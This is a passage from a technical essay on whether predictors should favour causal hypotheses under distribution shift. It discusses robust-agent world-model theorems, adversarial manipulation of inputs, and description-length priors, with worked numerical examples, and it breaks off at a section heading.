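This result counts against both sides, since the learner can identify neither the causal predictor nor the ideal mixture. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, raise a related problem for methods that look for invariant predictors. One standard guarantee requires training regimes that together cover every combination of causal and incidental features, which nobody can check with only a few regimes. They also argue that forcing a model to treat all regimes alike can make it discard information needed for accurate predictions.

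### When the target's own mechanism shifts

So far the intervention has acted on E. Suppose instead that a new strain of the virus makes everyone's illness more severe by k, so that Y = C + e + k. The causal predictor doesn't account for the strain, so its error is 1 + k². The patients' temperatures also rise by k, which raises the all-variable prediction by k/2. That prediction misses by (e + k − h)/2, so its error is 1/2 + k²/4. At k = 2 the errors are 5 for the causal predictor and 1.5 for the all-variable predictor, and the all-variable predictor has the smaller error for every value of k.

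If both mechanisms can shift, the best weight depends on which of them shifts more. Let k and d vary independently between regimes, with averages of zero and mean squares K and D. The mixture's average error is

(1 − w)²(1 + K) + w²(1 + D)

This is smallest at w = (1 + K)/(2 + K + D). When K and D are equal, the best weight is 1/2, which gives the all-variable predictor with no correction for shifts. When D is far larger than K, the weight approaches 0, which gives the causal predictor. When K is far larger than D, it approaches 1, and the best forecast is E, with exposure ignored.

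Anchor regression can also handle this case, because it allows the anchor to act directly on the target. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops the causal model. Its method needs only two training regimes with finite variances. It compares the average squares and products of the variables in the two regimes, then minimises the worst-case error over every regime in which these averages stay within a bound. The bound is the mean of the two training regimes' averages plus a chosen multiple of the difference between them.

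In one simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, the second regime shifts the target Y, its cause X₁ and its effect X₂, which equals −Y plus noise. The causal coefficients are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. As the weight on stability increased, the fitted coefficients moved towards 0.44 and −0.92, so the robust predictor relied mainly on the effect. They also prove that the robust and causal coefficients are equal under extra conditions, including that the average of Y given its causes is the same in both regimes. However, the guarantee does not extend to a future regime that differs from the training data in a quite different way.

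How often the target's mechanism shifts is an empirical question. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to be universal. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California. They cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who has argued that causal regularities often hold more narrowly than people suppose. A predictor built on the Tennessee result would overestimate the benefit of smaller classes in California, even though it uses a genuine cause.

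### Causes missing from the data

A mechanism can also appear to shift because one of its inputs is missing from the data. In the previous section's example, age (U) raises both exposure (C = U + n) and severity (Y = C + U + e) but isn't recorded. The fitted line, 1.5C, did worse than the causal forecast, C, when somebody assigned exposure at random. Now suppose that nobody intervenes on exposure, but the hospital starts to serve an older population in which U is higher by t on average. Severity rises by 2t on average, since age acts both directly and through exposure. The forecast C rises by only t, while 1.5C rises by 1.5t. The fitted line is closer because the extra 0.5 in its coefficient captures part of age's direct effect on severity, through the correlation between age and exposure.

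Adding another stand-in for age improves the forecast further. Let P = U + q be the number of earlier hospital stays, where q is independent noise with variance 1. P reflects age but does not affect severity. The best linear forecast from C and P on the original data is C + (C + P)/3.

| Forecast | Error when average age is t higher | Error at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2 + t² | 11 |
| 1.5C | 1.5 + t²/4 | 3.75 |
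| C + (C + P)/3 | 1.33 + t²/9 | 2.33 |

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that changes in unrecorded causes explain why using every variable so often works. In US data on who receives food stamps, for instance, state economic policies may affect both household income and receipt of the benefit, but the records do not include them. When a model is used in another state, these policies change, and variables that carry information about them become useful even if those variables cause nothing.

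In another simulation, the target rises with X within every regime but falls with X in the pooled data, because a hidden cause differs between regimes. A regression on X alone gives a slope with the wrong sign. Adding summary statistics of X for each regime, such as its mean and quantiles, corrects the sign, and adding a variable that reflects the hidden cause improves the forecasts further.

Reddy and colleagues also claim that a learner facing hidden common causes should learn relations specific to each regime, as well as any that are invariant. Their proof supports this claim less strongly than their simulations do, because it combines two inequalities that can both hold only when the inputs are as informative about the target within regimes, on average, as in the pooled data. The proof covers only that special case, though the claim may well be right more widely.

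### When an agent chooses the shift

Supporters of causal models can reply that assuming a bound on d may not be justified. Thermometers drift by accident and usually by a little, but an agent that gains from misleading the predictor will choose the most useful shift it can find. If it can write any number into the temperature record, D has no limit and the best weight on E is zero. Bengio is concerned about this situation.

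*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* models this as a game in which one player publishes a predictor and the other then intervenes on some of the inputs for its own benefit. In simulations with a linear model, the all-variable predictor did well when the second player could make only weak interventions. As stronger interventions were allowed, its error rose sharply, while the causal predictor's error did not change.

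The reply is weaker when the agent loses something by manipulating E. Suppose the agent gains one unit for each unit by which it raises the forecast, and loses cd²/2 by moving E by d. If the predictor puts weight w on E, this move raises the forecast by wd, so the agent's best choice is d = w/c. A smaller weight on E therefore gives the agent less reason to interfere. With c = 0.1, the agent moves E by 5 against the all-variable predictor, whose error rises to 6.75. But a mixture with a weight of about 0.15 on E leads to a shift of only 1.5 and has an error of about 0.8, still below the causal predictor's 1. The causal predictor becomes the best choice only as c falls to zero. A c near zero may be realistic for software editing a database, but less so for changing a patient's actual body temperature.

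Even a powerful agent may be unable to manipulate every variable. The same paper proves that a predictor based on the direct causes never gets worse when it also uses effects that the second player cannot manipulate, directly or indirectly. This result holds if that player wants either to maximise the error or to push the forecast in one direction while incurring a penalty for doing so. If the player has other aims, a predictor that uses only the direct causes can do better.

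Deciding which effects are safe to use as predictors requires knowledge of the mechanisms, and accuracy on past data can be a poor guide. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which ten recorded causes and one hidden cause determine a yes-or-no target. A variable W is normally an accurate reading of the hidden cause, and a variable Z is an effect of the target. The table gives the errors of three predictors in two training regimes and in a new regime where the mechanism of W has changed.

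| Inputs | First training regime | Second training regime | New regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z alone | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor performs poorly in every regime, though stably, because it lacks the hidden cause. Predicting from the effect Z works far better in every regime because Z's mechanism stays fixed. But a learner that picked the predictor with the lowest training error would choose the one that uses W, and would do little better than a coin toss in the new regime. Jalaldoust and colleagues show how to compute an upper limit on a predictor's error in an unseen regime, and how to search for the predictor with the lowest such limit. Their method can use variables that are not causes, but it requires a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may change.

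## The case that robust behaviour already requires a causal model

A system should forecast severity from exposure, from temperature or from both, depending on which mechanism has changed. To choose correctly after every change, it must know something about the mechanisms. On this third view, the prior need not favour causal hypotheses, because any system that performs well under enough interventions has learned the causal structure.

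The main support for the claim that robust behaviour requires a causal model is a theorem that Richens and Everitt published in 2024. They asked whether an agent has to learn a causal model to cope with new regimes, or whether other assumptions built into learning algorithms could be enough. To avoid presupposing the answer, they assumed nothing about the agent's design or training and looked only at its decisions.

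### Adapting to an announced change

A decision task in their paper consists of chance variables that describe the environment, a decision, and a utility that scores the decision given the state of the environment. The agent may see only some of the chance variables, and its policy is the rule that maps what it sees to a decision. Its regret in a regime is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy for that regime. In the hospital example, the decision is a forecast of severity and the utility is the negative squared error, so regret is the forecast's mean squared error minus the lowest achievable one.

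A robust agent has low regret in every regime. It is told which intervention has taken place, but must choose a policy without any data from the new regime. Neither the causal predictor nor the all-variable predictor is robust in this sense, because each applies the same formula in every regime.

| What changes | Best forecast for someone who knows of the change | Its error | Regret of C | Regret of (C + E)/2 |
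|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (C + E)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| thermometers read 2 too high | (C + E − 2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| independent noise of variance 3 replaces E | C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a new strain raises severity by 2 | (C + E + 2)/2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

An agent with the correct causal model can work out every forecast in the second column. An agent with the reversed model, E → Y → C, does equally well on undisturbed patients. But suppose this second agent is told that normally distributed noise of variance 3 has replaced E. Its model already treats E as noise of exactly that kind. It therefore keeps using (C + E)/2, which gives it a regret of 1 and shows that it has the wrong graph.

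The theorem requires robustness to local interventions, which apply a function to a variable's value without regard to any other variable. Examples include setting the variable to a constant, adding a fixed amount to it, and swapping yes for no. These interventions can be described without knowing the graph, so the theorem doesn't assume the knowledge it is meant to reveal. It also requires robustness to mixtures, which apply one local intervention with some probability and another otherwise. For instance, adding random noise to a thermometer's reading is a mixture of fixed offsets.

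### Reading a causal model off an agent's bets

Mixtures make the proof work. Suppose an agent bets on whether a variable X is 0 or 1 and wins one unit if it is right. Left alone, X is 1 with probability 0.3. We leave X alone with probability q, force it to 1 otherwise, and tell the agent what q is. The probability that X = 1 is then

0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

Betting on 1 is best as long as this is above 1/2, so the best bet flips at q = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. An observer who doesn't know the 0.3 can find the flip point by asking the agent for its bet at many values of q. If p is the unknown probability, then 1 − (1 − p)q = 1/2 at the flip point, and therefore

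p = 1 − 1/(2q)

With q = 0.714 this gives p = 0.3. The agent's bet on an undisturbed X would have shown only that p is below 1/2. (If p were above 1/2, we would force X to 0 instead.)

The same procedure can recover a whole causal model. Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a storm, can see the barometer's needle and always makes the best bet. We hold the air pressure at normal, then force a storm with probability 1 − q and otherwise do not interfere. The agent changes its bet at q = 0.526, where a storm and no storm are equally likely, so the chance of a storm at normal pressure is 5% when we do not interfere. If we hold the pressure low instead, the agent is indifferent only at q = 1, which gives a 50% chance. The two chances differ, so pressure affects storms. Moving the needle by hand changes neither value of q, which shows that the needle has no effect on storms.

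Next we leave the pressure alone. The bet now flips at q = 0.581, which gives an overall storm probability of 14%. Since storms occur on 50% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, the pressure must be low on 20% of days.

The needle's mechanism is harder to recover because the needle matters only as a clue to the storm. We hold the pressure low again. With probability q we prevent a storm and leave the needle alone, and otherwise we force both a storm and a falling needle. If the agent sees the needle fall, the odds of no storm to a storm are 0.9q to 1 − q, so the agent switches its bet at q = 0.526. The probability that the needle falls at low pressure is then (1 − q)/q = 0.9. At normal pressure the agent switches at q = 0.909, which gives a probability of 0.1. The observer has now recovered all five probabilities in the barometer model from bets on storms, and similar comparisons rule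 out the remaining arrows.

Theorem 1 states that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility, including those that affect it only through what the agent sees. The exceptions are finely tuned coincidences. For example, if X changes only the spread of Y, and the expected utility depends only on Y's average, X never affects the best decision.

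### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents are not optimal. If the betting agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it can choose either bet whenever their expected winnings differ by 0.1 or less. It may then switch bets anywhere between q = 0.643 and q = 0.786, so the observer's estimate of the true value, 0.3, may be anything from 0.22 to 0.36. If the regret is at most 0.01, the estimate must lie between 0.293 and 0.307.

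Theorem 2 generalises this result. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow at most in proportion to it. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may omit true arrows where the causal effect is weak, since an observer can't distinguish a small effect from an error of the same size.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the true causal model can work out the optimal policy for any utility and any soft intervention. If their model is slightly wrong, they can still find policies whose regret is at most proportional to the model's error. Together the theorems imply that an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret under local interventions.

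Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. Their program calculated the best decision after each intervention, and picked at random between the two options whenever the worse one stayed within the regret limit. Even when that limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure correctly identified which variable caused the other in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. This suggests that the procedure works even when agents make fairly large errors, at least in very small environments. Richens and Everitt trained no agents for this test, so it provides no evidence about what trained systems learn.

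### Agents with long-term goals

Discussions of capable AI are mostly about agents that pursue many goals, rather than agents that make the same decision in many altered environments. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem for agents with many goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

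The proof again looks for a point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent must pull it ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. At most two openings have a probability of 38%, so for r = 2 the best agent commits to more than two. At most three openings have a probability of 65%, so for r = 3 it commits to at most three. This switch shows that the door's probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more pulls would narrow the range. In general, the error in a transition probability P is at most

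√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.10 when n = 50 and 0.02 when n = 1,000. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only the next step. An agent that has one move to open the door needs to know only which lever is more likely to work. It will choose the same lever whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5, so an observer cannot work out either probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information that would bound the transition probabilities. The agent that bet on X also looked only one step ahead, but the observer could vary q until the bet changed, whereas an observer has nothing to vary when the environment is fixed and the goals are one-step.

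An agent with a single goal can also know very little, no matter how far ahead it plans. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the table of transition probabilities has 2,000 entries.

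Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in an environment of that size, then recovered a world model from each agent's choices. Agents with more training data could handle longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, so low average regret was apparently enough for this result.

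An agent needs less causal knowledge under the 2025 result than under the 2024 one. Transition probabilities describe how each action affects the next state, but they generally don't show which variables cause which when several change together. If a state records both the air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle, an agent can plan perfectly from the transition probabilities without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An AI system that can carry out a wide range of instructions in a familiar setting might still misjudge what happens when somebody tampers with the barometer.

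### Later extensions

The 2024 theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects the environment, and these make up most of what agents do. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which changes the traffic it drives through and the behaviour of other drivers. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the theorem's conclusion still holds for such tasks, again for agents that can adapt to distribution shifts.

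*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem about agents with many goals to cover agents that randomise and environments they see only in part. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) gives a similar result for partly observed environments that an observer can restart to put the agent in the same situation repeatedly.

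*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low average regret over a set of test goals instead of low regret on every goal. This fits real systems better and agrees with the 20-state experiment. Nayebi shows that when an agent sees only part of its environment, even perfect bets on future observations may reveal only which outcome is more likely. If the agent instead compares each outcome with lotteries that have different chances of winning, the chance at which it switches reveals the outcome's probability, much as the flip point did for X.

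Nayebi also limits the causal conclusion. The transition probabilities describe the effects of interventions only if choosing an action is an intervention, which his theorem adds as an assumption. Even perfect transition probabilities don't settle counterfactual questions about a particular case. If a lever and a button each open a door half the time, we can't tell from those figures whether the button would have worked on an occasion when the lever failed.

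### How much robustness the theorems assume

A recurring criticism is that the agent in the 2024 paper learns of the intervention directly. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents find out about changes through senses that are part of the world, whereas this agent in effect has an extra sense outside it. Richens and Everitt reply that the theorem also applies to an agent that has low regret without being told of the shift, because that agent could ignore the message if it were told and would still have low regret.

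The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that any such agent exists. The agent betting on X has no inputs, so if nobody tells it q, it must follow the same policy at every q. Even with the best possible randomisation, its regret is at least 0.29 at some q. The theorem doesn't apply to agents with poor information, because they can't be robust. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that isn't told about the shift, but keeps a probability for each combination of state and regime and updates these probabilities as it observes more. However, this agent plans with a causal model from the start, so it isn't evidence that robustness produces one.

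A more serious limitation is that the agent must cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it never sees. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms are related. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned less of the causal model, but do not prove how much less.

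Suppose such an agent, in the hospital model, is robust to every change in the thermometers but to no other changes. It must know that changing E does not affect Y. But the fork C ← Y → E, with suitable probabilities, has the same joint distribution as the true chain C → Y → E, and it implies the same best forecast after any change to E. An agent that used the fork would therefore adapt perfectly to any thermometer fault, but it would believe that illness causes exposure and wrongly conclude that reducing exposure would not help patients.

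In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the corresponding assumption in the 2025 theorem. They prove that, for any failure rate δ below 1, a non-optimal agent that chooses each action from only the current state and the goal will do worse than δ allows on some long enough goal. The two results are compatible because the 2025 theorem limits the length of goals. The new proof also does not cover agents with memory. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that one failure rate could describe an agent's performance on every goal.

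They propose to certify individual transitions instead. If an agent does well on goals that depend on one particular transition, its behaviour implies an accurate probability for that transition, even if it does very badly elsewhere. For P = 0.3, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is about 0.04, compared with 0.10 from the 2025 formula. The algorithm needs the true probability to issue a certificate, so it can check an agent only against an environment that somebody already understands.

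### What it means to have learned the model

Richens and Everitt describe a robust agent's policy as informationally equivalent to a causal model, meaning that anyone with one could calculate the other. This is weaker than it may sound, because the calculation still has to be done. Suppose an agent is a printed table that gives the best bet on X for every hundredth of q. The entry changes from 1 to 0 between q = 0.71 and q = 0.72, so a reader can calculate that P(X = 1) is between 0.296 and 0.306. But the table doesn't list this probability, and it can't be used to answer any other question until someone does the calculation. The reader also needs to know the utility function and the list of variables, and must be able to ask for the agent's decision under any mixture of interventions.

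The Alignment Forum essay calls the term "world model" misleading because it suggests that an agent reasons with some internal part that represents the world, whereas the theorem is only about behaviour. The essay compares the theorem to the classic result that a person with consistent preferences over gambles acts as if maximising a utility function, which does not imply that the person has such a function in mind. Richens and colleagues accept the same limitation for the 2025 theorem, which proves that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses one to plan.

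This may not matter much for prediction under interventions. If the agent's decisions remain good whatever people do to the environment, a hospital has little reason to care how the agent makes them. It matters more for Bengio's proposal, in which a system has to estimate the probability that an action will cause harm before anyone takes it. That requires an explicit answer to a causal question. If a policy only implies the answer, researchers would need a procedure to extract it, and so far they have demonstrated such procedures only in small artificial environments.

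### Robust agents and trained agents

The theorems imply that an agent without a model of the causal structure will fail after some intervention, but not that training will produce an agent that has one. Richens and Everitt themselves argue that training an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the incentive is useless if the training data don't determine which model is correct.

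A hospital that has only recorded undisturbed patients cannot tell from its records which of the two causal graphs is right, so no training method can guarantee low regret under interventions from those records alone. The missing information has to come from experiments, from data on other regimes or from an assumption that favours one graph over the other. The theorem holds whichever of these the agent relied on.

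The theorems show that robust agents must end up with causal knowledge, and a prior that favours causal hypotheses might be one way for them to acquire it. The theorems therefore don't support the claim that a learner can do without a causal prior. Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build agents around explicit world models, since an agent that can handle many long-term goals has to learn such a model anyway. The third view is strongest when training already includes a wide range of interventions, because the prior makes little difference to a learner that performs well on all of them.

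## Whether robustness is a reason to believe a hypothesis

A learner whose data include few interventions must rely more on its prior. Bengio would give causal hypotheses a higher prior probability because they stay accurate when agents act. That is a good reason to want a causal model, and it may also be a reason to believe one is true, depending on what the rival hypothesis claims and which data both must explain.

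### Belief and use

A prior should reflect how likely a hypothesis is to be true, and being useful under many conditions doesn't obviously make a hypothesis more likely to be true. For example, a hospital that worries about faulty thermometers can forecast severity from exposure alone as a precaution, and still believe that temperature reflects severity.

Treating a hypothesis as more probable because it is useful could be dangerous in a system that uses probabilities to judge harm. Suppose one hypothesis gives an action a 20% chance of causing harm, another gives it no chance, and the two are equally probable. The estimated risk is 10%. If the designers give the second hypothesis nine times the weight of the first because it is more useful, the estimate falls to 2%, although nobody has learned anything about the action.

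The causal model of the barometer implies the joint distribution for undisturbed days and also predicts the results of interventions. A claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so the causal model can't be more probable than the statement of those frequencies alone. It can only be more probable than a rival that also covers interventions, such as the hypothesis that storms follow 36% of falling needles no matter who moves the needle, and which of these two is true is a question of fact.

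Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, reject the demand that a causal model be true. They regard it as a tool for an agent with limited knowledge, who should ask whether it helps to treat the world as if it had certain causal properties. This may be a sensible account of how people think, but it doesn't support Bengio's safety argument, which requires the correct hypothesis to have enough probability.

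A better defence of giving robust hypotheses extra prior weight is that robustness and truth may have a common explanation. If the world consists of mechanisms that can change separately, a model that matches those mechanisms will be both accurate and robust. The extra weight would then rest on an assumption about the world, which data from several regimes can support or undermine.

### Counting parameters across regimes

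If a learner has to predict in many regimes, we should score its hypothesis on all of them, and a causal model can describe them all more briefly. For example, the chain A → B → C with yes-or-no variables needs five probabilities. Suppose there are ten more regimes, and in each one somebody sets a single variable by tossing a coin whose weighting is new to that regime.

The causal model keeps its five probabilities and adds one per regime for the coin, for a total of 15. A learner that fits every regime separately needs at least four new probabilities per regime, for a total of at least 45. For example, when a coin sets B, this learner must estimate the chance of A, the chance of B, and the chance of C for each value of B.

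The reversed chain, C → B → A, does as well as the true one on undisturbed data but does worse once the regimes differ. If somebody changes how often A occurs, all five of the reversed chain's probabilities need new values: the overall chance of C, the chances of B with and without C, and the chances of A with and without B.

| New probabilities needed | True chain | Reversed chain | Separate fits |
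|---|---|---|---|
| when a coin sets A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| when a coin sets B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| when a coin sets C | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total for four regimes on A, three on B, three on C and the undisturbed one | 15 | 43 | 49 |

A probability estimated from n records takes about half of log₂ n bits to state under a common rule, or 5 bits for 1,000 records. The reversed chain's 28 extra probabilities therefore take 140 bits. Describing the true chain also requires stating which variable the coin set in each regime, but this takes only about 16 bits in total. A prior that halves with every bit would therefore favour the true chain by more than 2¹²⁰ to one, without any special term for causality.

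Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) develop this idea formally in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*. A good description would store the rate at which things fall on Earth once, then apply it to apples in Europe and iron balls in Asia. They prove that when a few mechanisms serve many regimes, a description is shorter if it lists each distinct mechanism once and records which regime uses which. The reduction in length shrinks as the number of distinct mechanisms grows.

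One of their simulations has five regimes in which Y is a multiple of X plus noise. The causal model needs eight distinct numbers to describe all five: three variances for X, two for the noise, and three coefficients. The equivalent model from Y to X needs 11. With ten records per regime, the shortest overall description used fewer than eight numbers, because there was too little data to justify all eight.

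A shorter description doesn't prove that a model's causal arrows are right. If nobody knows which variables people intervened on, a defender of the reversed chain can always say that every mechanism changed in every regime. Wendong and colleagues accept this and define causality, in this setting, as a property of the program that gives the shortest description. Brevity counts as evidence about the world only if we also assume that real changes usually affect few mechanisms.

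The result also depends on the language used to measure description length. Wendong and colleagues describe a scheme that writes out the full table of probabilities for every regime. All descriptions then have the same length, so the preference for shared mechanisms disappears. Ordinary programming languages let a program define a mechanism once and call it repeatedly, so reusing mechanisms shortens the description.

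They add that the preference vanishes with unlimited data, because the data then take up almost the whole message. This is true of the average length per record, but the gap in total length does not shrink, so a Bayesian learner's odds still favour the shorter of two hypotheses that fit equally well. Enough data will justify describing mechanisms separately only when they are similar but not identical.

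### Whether a simplicity prior is enough

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is the most general use of a description-length prior. It uses that prior to weight every program that could have produced the observations, then predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. If a computable process generates a sequence of yes-or-no observations, the expected squared errors of these averaged predictions add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that process, however long the sequence. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, but the bound shows why brevity matters for prediction. When the observations come from many regimes, the shortest programs will tend to reuse mechanisms across them.

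The case is weaker when all the data come from one regime. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Under the algorithmic Markov condition, once we have the shortest description of an object's direct causes, knowing about other things that are not its effects shortens the object's own description by at most a constant. For example, if two essays share long passages, either one writer copied the other or both copied a third text.

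This condition cannot distinguish Markov-equivalent graphs, as Marx and Vreeken (2021) explain in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*. Describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y, up to a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore also postulate that the mechanisms share no information. A graph is then acceptable only if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of the graph's mechanisms.

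Their main example works like a heater that is on half the time. Suppose the room's temperature is normally distributed around 22 degrees when the heater is on and 18 when it is off, with a standard deviation of 1. We need three numbers to describe how the temperature depends on the heater: the midpoint of 20, the shift of 2 in either direction, and the standard deviation.

In the reversed model, the distribution of temperatures has two humps, and describing it takes the same three numbers. The chance that the heater is on rises with temperature along an S-shaped curve. The curve is described by its midpoint and steepness, both of which can be calculated from those three numbers. If temperature controlled the heater through an unrelated mechanism, this match would be a remarkable coincidence. Janzing and Schölkopf would reject the reversed model for this reason alone, before considering the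 alternative.

They prove that separate descriptions of the reversed mechanisms can be up to twice as long as those of the true ones, apart from a constant. Suppose the cause's distribution is one of 1,024 possibilities and the mechanism is independently one of another 1,024. Specifying both takes 20 bits. In the reversed model, each of the two parts can depend on both the original distribution and the original mechanism, so describing them separately may take 20 bits each, or 40 in total. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the causal direction starts about a million times more probable than the reverse.

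However, a program can store the original 20 bits and calculate both reversed parts from them by Bayes' rule, instead of describing each part separately. This adds only a fixed number of instructions, so an ordinary simplicity prior penalizes the reversed model by only a constant, whereas under the postulate the penalty grows with the complexity of the mechanisms. The same method would shorten the reversed chain in the ten-regime example, but only by storing the true chain inside it.

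The larger penalty comes from the belief that mechanisms in nature are independent of one another. Janzing and Schölkopf note that this independence is related to the stability of mechanisms under intervention, so it is the kind of assumption Bengio needs. If it is true, causal hypotheses are both more robust and more probable.

The postulate could still mislead in particular cases. Wendong and colleagues mention a cause that happens to have the same variance as the noise in its effect. Under the postulate, this shared value would count against the true direction. The postulate is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) instead uses minimum description length, which measures length within a restricted class of models.

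### Where the data cannot decide

With enough data, the prior usually stops mattering. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the posterior converges on the true theory if the records are independent draws from one distribution, the true theory has nonzero prior probability, and no two theories give the same distribution. The proof does not cover the hospital chain C → Y → E and its reversal, E → Y → C, because both give the same distribution for undisturbed patients. Their relative odds stay at their prior value however many such patients we record.

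A few experiments would change this. Suppose doctors could safely set a patient's temperature so that E = 3. The true chain predicts a severity with mean 0 and variance 2, and the reversed chain predicts a mean of 2 and a variance of 2/3. If the noise is normal, data from a typical patient would multiply the odds in favour of the true chain by about 31, which is equivalent to five bits of description length. About four such patients would cancel a prior that favoured the reversed chain by a million to one.

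The prior therefore matters most for interventions that nobody has tried, and these include many of the actions whose harm Bengio wants to predict. The causal hierarchy theorem shows how little we can learn about them from undisturbed data. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of question: what we would see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. The theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. Here "almost all" means that a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a similar result with a different definition of a negligible set.

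In the barometer example, the needle falls on 260 of 1,000 days, and there is a storm on 94 of those days. Holding the needle down would change nothing on those 260 days. If we assume nothing about causes, there could be a storm on all of the other 740 days or on none of them. P(storm | do(needle down)) could therefore be anything from 9.4% to 83.4%. This range would shrink to a single value only if the needle were down every day. We got 14% earlier by assuming that the needle does not affect the weather.

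Given the theorem, a learner needs causal assumptions, but these can be probabilistic. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) gives a case where a preference for simple models improves causal estimates even with unlimited data. His method adds a penalty for large coefficients to an ordinary regression. In the earlier example, where unrecorded age raises both exposure and severity, the fitted coefficient is 1.5 and the true one is 1. A penalty equal to the squared coefficient lowers the estimate to exactly 1.

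But if age raised exposure and lowered severity by the same amount, the fitted coefficient would be 0.5, and the same penalty would reduce it to 0.33, further from the truth. Janzing assumes that many hidden sources affect many inputs at random, so that confounding distorts the coefficients the same way a small sample does. He asks readers not to cite the result without its strong assumptions. Held-out records can't show how large the penalty should be, because they contain the same confounding.

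### Learners that never act

Critics argue that an AI system that only observes and predicts cannot discover causes. Lange and Kording give some support to this view. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but we can't learn from more records of the same kind whether struggling students should study less. To find out, we need either expert knowledge or a different kind of data, from interventions or from natural events that resemble experiments. Lange and Kording point out that people often avoid the problem by trying things and seeing what happens.

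The objection is right about undisturbed data, but the learner doesn't have to intervene itself. If a medical journal reports that doctors assigned a treatment at random, the results are as strong evidence for a reader as for the doctors. The four patients in the temperature experiment would shift the odds just as far for a system that only read their records. But such a system can't choose which experiments to run, so it may never see the one that would distinguish between its remaining hypotheses.

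Recorded actions are also often not interventions in the required sense. Suppose a useless drug goes to 80% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, in a hospital with 1,000 of each. If 30% of the severe cases and 2% of the mild ones die, the death rate is 27% among treated patients and 7% among the rest. A learner that treated the doctors' choices as random would conclude that the drug kills people, and to avoid this mistake it has to know or infer why the doctors acted as they did.

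### Speed of adaptation as evidence

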